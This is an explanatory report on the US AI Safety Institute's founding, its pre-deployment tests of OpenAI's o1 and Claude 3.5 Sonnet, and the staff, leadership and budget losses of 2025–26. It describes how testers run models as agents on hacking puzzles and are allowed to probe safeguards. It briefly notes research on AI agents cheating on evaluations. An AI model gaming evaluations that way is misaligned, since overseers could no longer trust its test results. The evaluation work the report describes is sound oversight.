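# Staff, leadership and budget losses at the US government's AI evaluation institute in 2025

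## What was the US AI Safety Institute, and what could it do at the start of 2025?

The US AI Safety Institute was a small federal office that tested advanced AI models, researched better ways to test them, and wrote guidance for the companies that build them. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency within the Department of Commerce. During 2025 the institute's founding director left, NIST laid off staff and faced a proposed budget cut, and the Commerce Department renamed the institute. The office still tests models.

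The institute was called the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST (2025) listed the first change among its announcements of 10 June. The institute has always been part of NIST, and its agreements with AI developers are still voluntary, according to its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

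### Origins and legal footing

NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory for the physical sciences. According to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024), it had 3,400 employees and about 3,500 guest researchers, students and postdocs. Its scientists set standards for weights and measures, and had worked on speech recognition since the 1990s and on bias in facial recognition for decades. The agency develops measurement methods and publishes standards that others choose to adopt, but it does not regulate anyone.

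The institute grew out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The United States and the United Kingdom both announced institutes at the British government's AI Safety Summit the following month, and *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) groups them with Japan's as the first of their kind. The American institute was then little more than an announcement. In February 2024, the Commerce Department was still writing that NIST "will" house it.

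Congress had no part in creating the institute, and the companies most involved with it wanted Congress to establish it in law. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes two letters making the case. Leading AI companies asked Congress in July 2024 to give the institute a basis in statute. A second letter in October, signed by companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, asked for an authorization before the end of the year. (An authorization is a law that permits spending up to a ceiling but provides no money.) Industry groups were still asking in mid-December, Bloomberg Government reported.

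The institute also had no power over the companies it worked with. In an interview published as CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said that it was not a regulator and that its guidance was a set of best practices. Its July 2024 draft guidance on preventing the deliberate misuse of powerful models had seven objectives and 21 recommended practices, all voluntary. The executive order did place one obligation on developers, who had to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, roughly ten times what the largest models then on the market had needed. But the Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, was in charge of that rule and had not finished writing it as of July 2024.

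The institute therefore needed developers' consent to get access to unreleased models. On 29 August 2024 it announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release, do joint research with the companies on evaluating risks, and work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the memoranda are not legally binding. Kelly had told CSIS a month earlier that all of the leading developers had committed to work with the institute on tests, but the August announcement covered only these two.

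### People and money

On 7 February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had helped write the executive order, as the institute's director, and Elham Tabassi, a long-serving NIST scientist, as chief technology officer in charge of the main technical programs (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). She added five more people to the leadership on 16 April.

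Paul Christiano, head of AI safety, was the most important of the five for testing. His job, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, focusing on capabilities that matter for national security. He had led a team at OpenAI that pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, and he had launched an early effort to have outsiders evaluate companies' models. Adam Russell, chief vision officer, shaped strategy; Mara Campbell ran operations as acting chief operating officer and chief of staff; Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist on leave, advised and dealt with civil society groups; and Mark Latonero handled relations with other countries. The institute could therefore lose a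 good deal of its testing ability or almost none, depending on which of the five left.

The number of staff below the leadership is unclear. In July 2024, Kelly spoke of recruiting researchers from MIT and Stanford to work alongside NIST's own scientists, but gave no total. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) gives a figure of roughly 3,400 for all of NIST, including the institute. Without a headcount for January 2025, nobody can calculate what percentage of the institute's staff later left, so claims that it lost "most" or "few" of its people deserve some suspicion.

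Congress had provided $10 million for the US institute. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Kelly for CSIS, put the UK institute's budget at £50 million a year, or about $65 million, and its technical staff at "dozens". On those figures, the US institute had less than a sixth of the UK institute's budget, though it could also borrow experts from much larger agencies.

### One test, step by step

The clearest example of what all this made possible is the test of o1, a model that OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. The US and UK institutes examined it together, each running its own tests, and compared findings. NIST's short summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, and a longer technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain their methods.

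OpenAI gave both institutes a version of o1 for a limited period before its release. That version differed slightly from the one the public would get, as it lacked some of the planned safety measures and often made mistakes when using software tools or putting its answers in the required format.

Staff then built an environment for the model to work in. For many of the tests they ran o1 as an agent. Software gave the model a task, a list of tools and a record of everything it had done so far, turned its reply into a command, ran the command on an isolated virtual computer, added the result to the record, and repeated the process. The tools included a command line, a Python interpreter and, for the cybersecurity tasks, a program that takes compiled software apart. Before the full run, staff tried the tests on a separate set of practice tasks, read the results by hand and adjusted the prompts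 and environments. They still found some faults after the full run, so they went back to the practice tasks, added simple mechanisms to help the model recover from its errors, and ran the full set again.

This work is easy to overlook because it is barely visible in the final scores. If the staff had stopped after one pass, o1 would probably have scored lower, and readers of the published report could not have known whether the model was weak or the test was badly fitted to it. US AISI and UK AISI warned that a version of o1 with better tool use might do better on many of the evaluations.

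For cybersecurity, the institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking puzzles from four professional competitions. Each puzzle requires breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden string of text. Each model got ten attempts at each puzzle, with up to 100 messages per attempt. The main measure was the share of puzzles a model solved at least once. o1 solved 18 of the 40 (45%), compared with 35% for the best of the older models the institute tested. The success rates per attempt were closer, at 35% and 30%.

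A gap of ten points on 40 puzzles is only slightly larger than the standard error of a single score. The two institutes calculated the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of scores across tasks by the square root of one less than the number of tasks. For a score of 45%, that gives $\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.55 / 39} \approx 0.08$, or eight percentage points. The comparison is somewhat firmer than that because every model faced the same puzzles, and o1 solved everything that any of the others solved plus three cryptography puzzles that none of them had, but the difference is still only a handful of puzzles. More tasks would have made the result more precise, but someone would have had to write them or pay for them.

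After the automated scoring, cybersecurity experts from the institute, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the transcripts of the models' attempts. They gave their opinions on how hard and realistic the puzzles were, and on what the models might be able to do in real operations. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. A university or private evaluator could also run Cybench, but would struggle to get NSA analysts to review the transcripts.

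An earlier biology test gives the best idea of how much expertise adds to a score. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that the institute tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, on multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, the model scored well below human experts in every category but one. When the institute's staff gave it bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Testing it only without tools would have wrongly suggested that it was well behind the experts on sequence work.

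Money and time limited the testing. For o1, the two institutes spent much less on each task than it would cost to have a person do it, and they wrote that their results may therefore understate what the model could do for a user willing to pay for more attempts. They also expected that the public, with more time, would get better performance from the model than they had.

The institutes shared their findings with OpenAI before o1's release but did not publish them until 18 December, thirteen days after it. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* came out four weeks after that model did. OpenAI's own safety report on o1 mentioned the institutes' tests but left out the results. The institutes' technical report carried a disclaimer that it should not be read as a judgment on whether o1 was safe to release. The technical report and NIST's summary also give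 different figures for the UK institute's "apprentice"-level hacking tasks, possibly because of an error. In the technical report, o1 solved 46% of them, level with the best older model, while in the summary it solved 36%.

A company's permission matters less once anyone can download its model. In October and November 2024, NIST's institute joined its British and Singaporean counterparts in testing Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already released for download. They used standard question sets, including some they knew were too easy for current models, because the aim was to practice working together. This kind of testing can continue even if every voluntary agreement lapses, but it can only start after a model's release.

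### Why a new office was exposed

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which he could do without Congress because it was not a statute. The revocation did not abolish the institute, as Meyer noted, since the office was part of an agency with its own legal existence. But it removed the document that had set many of the institute's tasks, and no law backed the institute in the order's place. The institute had supporters in both parties. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, had praised NIST's AI work to Bloomberg Government in December as an efficient way to provide technical services across government. Senator Ted Cruz, who was about to take over the committee that oversees commerce and science, was a vocal critic of the order.

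The institute was also vulnerable because it was new. Federal workers are usually on probation for their first year or two in a post, as are some who have recently been promoted, and agencies can dismiss them far more easily than established staff. The administration's early cuts targeted this group, which in most agencies is only a small part of the workforce. But the institute had started hiring in 2024, so most of its staff were still on probation, according to Meyer, and cuts that had nothing to do with AI could have removed most of them. Departures at the top made things worse. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year, and Kelly announced her own departure in early February.

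### Planned losses, and losses nobody can see

News coverage in those weeks often described losses before they had happened. On 19 February 2025 Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported, from unnamed sources, that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs imminently, and it described the institute as already "gutted". A day later Meyer wrote that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 people at NIST and that this might prove fatal for the institute. Both were reporting a plan, and some plans are never carried out. The institute loses staff only when people leave, and funding only when Congress provides less money. The president's budget request, the sum he asks Congress to provide, has no effect by itself. A plan to fire people can still cause losses, because someone who expects dismissal may take another job first.

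Outsiders see only part of what the institute does. Its evaluation capacity is what it is able to test, which depends on its specialists, money, computing, access to models and working methods. Its reported output is the evaluations, guidance and research it makes public. In the late-2024 tests, the UK institute examined both models' biological capabilities but chose not to publish its findings, so its reports did not show its full capacity. Reports can also continue after capacity is lost. The US institute's published tests of o1 relied on public question sets, which a much smaller team could keep running and reporting scores on. That team's reports might look much like the old ones even if nobody was left to fix the model's tool errors, build the biology software or find an NSA analyst to read the transcripts.

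## How did the institute lose its founding director, and who has led it since?

Elizabeth Kelly left the institute on Wednesday 5 February 2025, two days short of a year after Raimondo named her director. She announced her departure in a LinkedIn post. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) quotes her as confident that the institute's "future is bright", and Fortune (2025) quotes her as writing that no other group in the US government could match its technical skill. Neither passage gives a reason for her departure, and she did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Unnamed sources told Reuters that week about a canceled trip to Paris but added nothing about her.

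Her reasons for leaving are therefore unclear. Sixteen days earlier, Trump had revoked the executive order she had helped write, and officials who arrive with one administration often leave when the next one starts. She may well have chosen to go, but the timing would also fit the new administration having asked her to leave.

Kelly later joined Anthropic, one of the two companies that had signed testing agreements with the institute while she ran it. Concordia's short biography, *Elizabeth Kelly*, lists her as Anthropic's Head of Beneficial Deployments. It doesn't date the move, so it doesn't help explain why she left the government.

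### The Paris summit

The institute missed a major international meeting within a week of losing its director. France was hosting around 100 countries at an AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February, a successor to Britain's 2023 summit. On 7 February, Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that none of the institute's technical staff would be in the American delegation. Vice President JD Vance was leading the delegation, and a White House spokesperson said it would include Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

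The report of the exclusion cites three unnamed people, two of them close to the planning. Axios also reported during the week of the summit that the institute's staff had been left out. The institute and the two departments involved did not immediately comment on the first report.

The exclusion is weak evidence of how the administration viewed the institute. According to Reuters' sources, the administration had scrapped plans for Commerce and Homeland Security officials in general to attend, including the institute's representatives, and it may have done so only because it wanted a small delegation run from the White House. The institute missed a chance to meet its foreign counterparts, but there is no sign that the exclusion affected any testing.

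### Fourteen months with no named director

NIST also lacked a permanent director after Laurie Locascio left to run the American National Standards Institute, a nonprofit that administers industry standards. The administration appointed Craig Burkhardt as NIST's deputy director in January 2025, and he became acting director. Burkhardt, a lawyer, had been the Commerce Department's chief counsel for technology from 2003 to 2006. He had also been head lawyer on NIST's investigation of the World Trade Center collapse, according to NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology Minutes, June 10-11, 2025*.

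The director of NIST needs Senate confirmation, and federal law limits how long an acting director can serve. Axios reported in February 2025 that Burkhardt could serve for 210 days from the date of the vacancy, until "roughly August". Trump had not yet nominated anyone. NIST's *Our Leadership Team* web page, last updated on 10 February 2026, still listed Burkhardt as acting director about six months after that date. This may have been legal, because the law allows more time when a post is already empty as a new president takes office, and while a nominee is waiting for the Senate.

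The Commerce Secretary chooses the institute's director without Senate confirmation, so the limit did not apply to Kelly's old job. The department could have replaced her within days, but it could also leave the job empty indefinitely.

The director's post seems to have been empty until April 2026. On 10 June 2025, NIST announced seven leadership changes, six of them acting appointments, and none was at the institute. The minutes of that month's meeting list 18 members of NIST's leadership board as present and identify none of them as the institute's head. Kevin Stine, who ran a different part of NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory, explained NIST's plans for AI at the meeting, including a proposed center that would work with the institute and with industry. The February 2026 web page doesn't list a head of the institute either, but this is weak evidence because the page covers only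 the top few people at NIST and also omits the laboratory directors.

The best clue to who was in charge is a presentation that NIST (2026) prepared for 27 March 2026. Andrew Kane, the institute's chief of staff, introduced the institute, though a director would have been the obvious choice if there had been one. Kane may have been running the institute day to day, with Burkhardt formally above him, but a slide with his name and title isn't enough to establish that.

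### Burns, Fall and Raman

In April 2026 the Commerce Department finally chose a director, Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. The appointment collapsed within days, and there are two accounts of what happened.

The Commerce Department's version appeared in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, on 23 April. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org* (Mitchell, 2026), the department picked Burns but selected Chris Fall instead while Burns was still in the onboarding process. An official thanked Burns for his "willingness to serve".

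Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relays a different account, reported by the Washington Post, in which Burns started work on Monday and the White House forced him out on Thursday because officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic. The Post cited people who asked for anonymity to describe private conversations.

The accounts differ mainly on who made the decision and why. They are closer on whether Burns had started, because the Thursday in question was 23 April, the day Mitchell's story came out, and a new federal employee in his fourth day could fairly be described as still onboarding. The Post's version seems more likely on this point. According to a note on Mitchell's story, the original wording was that Burns "would leave" the institute, which implies that he had arrived. The Associated Press also wrote in November, in a story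 ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), that the government had hired a director in April and fired him within days.

The Post's account of the motive relies on anonymous sources, but it fits the circumstances. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security", as Mitchell notes. Experience at a leading AI company had helped qualify Paul Christiano to run the institute's tests in 2024. If the Post's sources are right, such experience could now count against a candidate, at least if the company was Anthropic.

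Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research, according to MeriTalk. He led the institute for about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation in July 2026 and gave no reason. An official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, and that the new NIST director, Arvind Raman, had spent several weeks reviewing candidates to succeed him.

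A search was already under way, which suggests that the department expected the departure. But in April a department spokesman had told Mitchell that Fall would be "the next Director" and would provide the scientific leadership to make America the world leader in evaluating AI models, without mentioning a temporary arrangement. The department may always have intended a short stay and not wanted to say so, or it may have decided to describe the appointment as temporary once Fall was leaving.

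Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became the institute's acting director while remaining director of NIST. Axios dates his swearing-in at NIST to 30 June, though Boeckl (2026), in *NIST Organizational Updates*, was already presenting him as NIST director on 16 June. Either way, he had led NIST for only a few weeks when he took on the institute. In July the Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent successor "in the coming weeks". On 8 November, ABC News reported that the institute still had no permanent leader and that Raman was filling in.

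| Period | Head of the institute | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to 5 February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly, director | She left; no reason known |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | No director named in NIST's documents | The Commerce Department chose Burns |
| April 2026, about four days | Collin Burns, director (the department's account has him still onboarding) | The White House forced him out, or the department changed its mind |
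| Late April to July 2026 | Chris Fall, director | He resigned; no reason given |
| From July 2026 | Arvind Raman, acting director and head of NIST | Still acting on 8 November 2026 |

In the 21 months between Kelly's departure and that November report, the institute had a director who was not merely acting for about three.

### What a missing director costs

NIST's official biography of Elizabeth Kelly describes the director's job as leading and managing the institute and coordinating its work with other AI programs in NIST, the Commerce Department and the rest of government. The day-to-day technical work turned out to be the part of the institute's work that least needed a director.

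In the March 2026 presentation, with the director's job still vacant, NIST reported that the institute was testing American and Chinese models and had published research on how AI agents cheat on evaluations. The institute was also taking public comments until 31 March on draft guidelines for automated evaluations, and its request for information about the security of AI agents had drawn about 400 submissions. Specialists can do this work under a chief of staff, as long as they remain at the institute. The lack of a director alone doesn't explain the institute's later halt in publishing, which Congress began asking about in August 2026, because the institute had been publishing throughout the long vacancy.

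The institute's existing agreements with companies survive a director's departure because they bind the office, not the person who negotiated them. In March 2026, NIST still counted leading AI developers among the partners with which the institute had memoranda, along with the UK institute and the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the federal government. The memoranda allowed the institute to ignore a company's terms of service when trying to break through a model's safeguards.

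One would expect a director to matter when the institute makes new agreements, because a company handing over an unreleased model wants somebody senior to promise that its secrets are safe. The timing partly fits this. OpenAI and Anthropic signed under Kelly, and a security-testing agreement with Microsoft, Google and xAI was public by May 2026, soon after Fall took over. But Fall had been in the job for a few weeks at most, so staff had probably done much of the negotiating before he arrived.

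The government was an inconsistent partner even when the institute had a director. In the same month, the Commerce Department deleted the web page describing the agreement and never explained why, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. In June, the White House issued an executive order asking companies to submit new models for voluntary review 30 days before release. A director of the institute could at best have tried to influence these decisions.

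The institute also kept trying to hire while it had no director. During the vacancy it put out NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, an open invitation to AI experts that offered federal jobs and guest researcher positions, among other ways to get involved. But in March 2026 NIST was asking its outside advisory committee how to recruit talented AI researchers faster, which suggests that recruitment was not going well. It is hard to say how much the vacancy contributed. Experts considering an offer would have wanted to know who would be in charge, and for most of this period nobody could have told them, but they would also have read about the layoffs.

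The clearest effect of the vacancy was that the institute lost its voice in government. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June 2025 that he would rename and reform the institute, probably the most important decision anyone made about it that year, it had no director to argue for or against the change. Lutnick presented it as a break with "censorship and regulations". Staff could still speak to their counterparts in other agencies, including through a task force of specialists on the national security risks of AI, but administrations don't settle their AI policy in such groups. The institute chairs the task force, whose members include the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Energy and Homeland Security, and NIST listed it as active in March 2026.

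A vacancy is only part of the explanation, because filling the job evidently did not guarantee the institute a place in the administration's plans. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. It named Commerce and Homeland Security among the participants but not the institute, as NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* points out, although assessing cybersecurity risks is one of the institute's main tasks. Fall had not yet resigned when the program began.

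### Reporting to the White House

By November 2026 the institute had closer ties to the White House, though these had not given it a director. ABC News, citing two former government officials with knowledge of the conversations, reported that institute officials had recently been asked to report informally to an unnamed White House office. The sources spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute, but said Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force" and commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers.

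The institute's findings could affect decisions on serious matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and critics fear that White House officials might alter or bury results that are inconvenient to the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make these decisions. NIST, a science agency at one remove from the White House, provides some insulation, but an informal line to the White House bypasses it. Raman might object if somebody asked the institute to soften a result, but he is also running all of NIST and may not hear about it.

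Others think that being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. This view has some merit, since the institute was left out of both Paris and Gold Eagle while it was distant from the White House, and independence does little for an office that nobody in power listens to. The institute's allocation was still $10 million a year at the time of the report.

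How much independence the institute still had to lose depends partly on the Burns affair. If the Post's sources are right, the White House was already deciding in April who could run the institute, months before anyone asked the staff to report to the White House. But critics fear that the White House will see test results before they are final, which is different from choosing a director. Outsiders would normally check for interference by comparing the institute's published evaluations with those of other testers, but they cannot do this for new models while the institute is publishing nothing.

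## How many people did the 2025 layoffs remove?

NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees on 3 March 2025, about 15% of the 497 it had reportedly been preparing to cut. Few of the 73, and possibly none, worked at the institute. NIST as a whole lost more than 700 people during the year, but most of them left in other ways.

### From 497 to 73

The plan started outside the Commerce Department, at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency. Shortly after Trump's inauguration, OPM told agencies to list their probationary employees and justify each one's role. On 13 February it told agencies to start firing these employees and to finish by 17 February, according to Government Executive's *Some agencies are still firing probationers while others have recalled theirs* (2025).

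NIST missed that deadline. The figure of 497 comes from Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff*, published on 19 February. The 497 included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half of the staff who ran NIST's programs under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American semiconductor manufacturing. Axios gave no number for the institute but wrote that the cuts meant it "is gutted".

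Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) was more cautious that afternoon. It reported that NIST was preparing to fire "as many as roughly 500" people and that some had received verbal notices that day. Some of its sources said that officials had not yet decided how far the cuts would go, and it reported that the institute's staff "could also face cuts". Both outlets relied on unnamed sources, and their figures for the CHIPS offices match, so they may have been describing the same list, but they differed over what it meant for the institute.

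NIST then planned to carry out the firings on Friday 28 February. That week William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that OPM had no authority to fire another agency's employees under "any statute in the history of the universe". His ruling applied to only a handful of agencies, not including the Commerce Department, and did not order anyone rehired. NIST paused the firings anyway, but the Patent and Trademark Office, also part of Commerce, fired 86 people. NIST dismissed the 73 the following Monday.

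There seems to be no official explanation of why the number fell so far. Broadband Breakfast's *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns* (2025) reports that three Democratic members of Congress had written to Lutnick on 25 February to object. Alsup's ruling may have made the department more cautious, but it can't fully explain the drop, since NIST fired people despite it.

### Did the institute lose anyone?

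Axios reported that 42 of the 73 people dismissed were in the CHIPS offices. That leaves 31 from the rest of NIST, so by this count the institute lost at most 31 people. This limit doesn't rule out a large loss, because the institute had only started hiring the year before and 31 people could have been a large part of its staff. But the institute would have lost 31 only if every dismissal outside the CHIPS offices was there, in an agency of about 3,400 people.

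Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* reports that NIST had hired the 42 under provisions of the CHIPS and Science Act that let it recruit experts in critical technology fields. An AI researcher could well qualify, so if the institute used that hiring power, some of its staff might be among the 42, and the limit would rise to 73.

Axios' version is more likely to be right. Reuters' *US CHIPS Act office lays off about a third of its staff* says that the office overseeing $39 billion of chip manufacturing subsidies laid off about 40 probationary employees that Monday. Government Executive's source also said that most of the 73 worked in the CHIPS for America office. If about 40 of the 42 worked on chip subsidies, hardly any of them could have been at the institute.

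Accounts of the CHIPS losses conflict on the share of staff who left. A dismissed employee quoted by Nextgov said that two-thirds of the CHIPS staff had gone. SiliconANGLE's *Trump administration reportedly fires dozens of staffers from CHIPS Act office* (2025), citing Reuters, puts departures of all kinds within a week at 60 of the subsidy office's 140 employees (43%). The employee may have counted differently, or repeated the February forecast that 67% of one group of CHIPS staff would go.

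Axios reported that none of the 73 people dismissed were technical staff. If this is correct, the dismissals did not include the researchers who build and run the institute's tests, though they could have included somebody in operations or policy. Axios' *Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025), published the day after the firings, reported that the institute "has so far been spared" even though most of its employees were on probation. It attributed this to opposition in Congress, support from the technology industry and the staff's technical expertise.

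*On the US AI Safety Institute*, a post published on 6 March 2025 by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, also says that firing everyone on probation would have been "an existential threat" because virtually all of the institute's staff were probationary, but that the threat "did not come to fruition".

Axios' story was mainly about Elon Musk, whose cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), was driving many of the government's layoffs. His AI company, xAI, had signed a testing agreement with the institute under Biden but never announced it. Some former officials and industry watchers told Axios that the agreement was a good sign for the institute's future. Their guess is reasonable, but there is no evidence that Musk protected the institute.

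The layoffs most likely removed nobody from the institute, or a very few people in non-technical jobs. An office described as "spared" could still have lost a few people, and neither Axios nor the Foundation for American Innovation states that nobody at the institute was dismissed. No other source settles the question. On 6 March, Van Hollen (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that funds the Commerce Department, asked Lutnick for a list of everyone dismissed, by bureau and position. Two weeks later, Oregon's congressional delegation (2025) asked for a breakdown of the NIST firings by office. A full answer to either letter could show how many people the institute lost, but none seems to be public.

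### Reinstated, then fired again

On 13 March, ten days after the NIST firings, a second judge appeared to reverse them. James Bredar, a federal judge in Maryland, ordered 18 departments and agencies, including Commerce, to reinstate their fired probationary employees by the following Monday. The government had claimed to be firing people for poor performance, but Bredar found that it had not assessed anyone individually, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fired Workers at 18 Agencies Reinstated in Court Blow to Trump* (2025). He concluded that the firings were really reductions in force, the federal term for layoffs that must follow a set legal procedure. According to FedScoop's *Agencies that fired 25,000 federal workers comply with court-ordered reinstatements*, that procedure includes notifying the affected state when a layoff involves at least 50 employees in one "competitive area",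 which the government had not done.

The Commerce Department told a court that it had fired 791 of its roughly 9,000 probationary employees, according to CBS News' *Court records show how many federal workers were fired and rehired*. It had already brought back 27 for operational reasons and had now notified the other 764 of their reinstatement. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of March 17, 2025* lists NIST among the agencies covered.

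These totals cover the whole department, but the 791 almost certainly include the 73 from NIST. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the department's weather and ocean agency, had fired roughly 650 people. Together with the 86 from the patent office and the 73 from NIST, that makes about 809, which is close to 791 given that the NOAA figure is rounded.

The Commerce Department put reinstated employees on paid leave, so for about three and a half weeks NIST would have been paying its dismissed employees to stay at home. On 9 April a federal appeals court suspended a longer-lasting order that Bredar had issued on 1 April, according to Oregon Department of Justice's *Mass Firings of Probationary Employees* (2025), and the department began firing people again the next day. Its acting general counsel wrote to NOAA employees that the department was "reverting your termination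 action to its original effective date", according to Boulder Reporting Lab's *NOAA workers in Boulder reinstated, but it's unclear for how long* (2025).

Nobody seems to have reported separately on the second round at NIST. The Hill's *Commerce refires probationary employees as court order lifts* (2025) mentions the department and NOAA. But the same lawyer was handling the matter for the whole department, so NIST's employees were probably treated the same way.

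In the California case, Alsup also ordered reinstatements on 13 March, but only at six departments, and Commerce, which includes NIST, was not one of them. The Supreme Court blocked that order on 8 April. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a court later ruled the probationary firings illegal but did not require the government to take many of the workers back. Some fired federal workers eventually returned to their jobs, a few as late as December. If any of them were from NIST, the lasting loss from the March firings was slightly smaller than 73.

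### Everyone else who left NIST

NIST's own count for the spring was much larger. Its slides, *Budget Updates and Discussion*, put the reduction in the agency's staff at approximately 420 as of May 2025 and attributed it to three voluntary programs and the probationary cuts. The best known of the three, deferred resignation, let employees who agreed to resign or retire by 30 September stop working and keep their salaries until then, according to *Agency Workforce Changes*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The other two were early retirement and a cash payment for leaving voluntarily.

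The total kept rising after May. Zhang calculated from OPM's workforce data that more than 700 people left NIST during 2025 and that its staff shrank by 17%. The federal civilian workforce shrank by about 10%. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reports that Kevin Stine, the head of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, also told a meeting in early 2026 that NIST had lost more than 700 positions.

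The 700 departures and the 17% net loss are only roughly consistent. New hires made up no more than 2% of the workforce at the science agencies, so a net loss of 17% means about 19% of NIST's employees left. If 700 people were 19% of the staff, NIST started the year with about 3,700 employees, but journalists usually gave 3,400. The two figures may come from different ways of counting staff.

Only about 80 of the people who left NIST used deferred resignation, and OPM's data show none leaving through a reduction in force. Combining this with the May figure gives a rough breakdown by route:

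| How people left NIST in 2025 | Number | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal while on probation | 73 | Axios; a few may have returned |
| Deferred resignation | About 80 | Zhang |
| Reduction in force | None | Zhang |
| Early retirement and buyouts, to May | Perhaps 270 | The 420 reported by NIST, less the dismissals and deferred resignations |
| All other departures, including ordinary resignations and retirements and expired terms | Perhaps 280 or more | The rest of the 700 |

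The last two rows are estimated by subtraction. They assume that NIST and OPM classified people the same way, but someone who accepted deferred resignation and then retired could appear under either heading. OPM's count of deferred resignations may also be too low. When OPM added data for January 2026, NASA's staff loss since Trump took office doubled from 12% to 24%, almost entirely because of deferred resignations. But the percentages for the other science agencies barely changed, so the NIST total is probably about right.

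None of these sources counts expired terms separately. This omission matters because NIST can remove a scientist without a dismissal by letting a fixed-term appointment lapse, and the February list included 74 postdocs, who usually work on such terms. However many terms expired, the dismissals account for only about a tenth of NIST's departures in 2025.

A second threat of mass layoffs that year was also largely not carried out. The White House had told agencies to submit plans for large-scale reductions in force by 13 March, and House Democrats wrote to Lutnick in early April to protest against the reductions planned at NIST. During the government shutdown in October, the departments of Commerce, Energy, and Health and Human Services together issued around 1,300 layoff notices. A court blocked those notices, and Congress then blocked them until 13 February 2026. The table therefore shows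 no reductions in force, although they had been planned and NIST's employees knew about the plans.

Some of the 700 probably left because of such threats, but it is hard to say how many without knowing how many people leave NIST in a normal year. The gap between NIST's 17% and the government's 10% is only a rough guide, because scientists and engineers have better job prospects outside government than many other federal workers do.

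Stine's laboratory gives some idea of how these departures affected technical work. It lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, leaving 289. Fierce Sensors relayed a report that about a dozen of NIST's top cybersecurity officials were leaving at once. Yet the laboratory's queue of encryption products waiting for government approval had fallen to about six months, from nearly two years in 2020. David Hawes, who manages that program, said the progress had come "in spite of the loss" and that the queue would be even shorter if those people had stayed.

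There is no equivalent figure for the institute. It would have lost about one person in six at NIST's rate and nearly one in four at the laboratory's, but neither is a safe estimate because its researchers could get jobs at the companies whose models they were testing. The government also froze federal hiring in January 2025, and the freeze was still in force, with no end date, in February 2026. Unless the institute got exemptions, the freeze may have hurt it more than the March firings, because it was a new office that had expected to keep growing.

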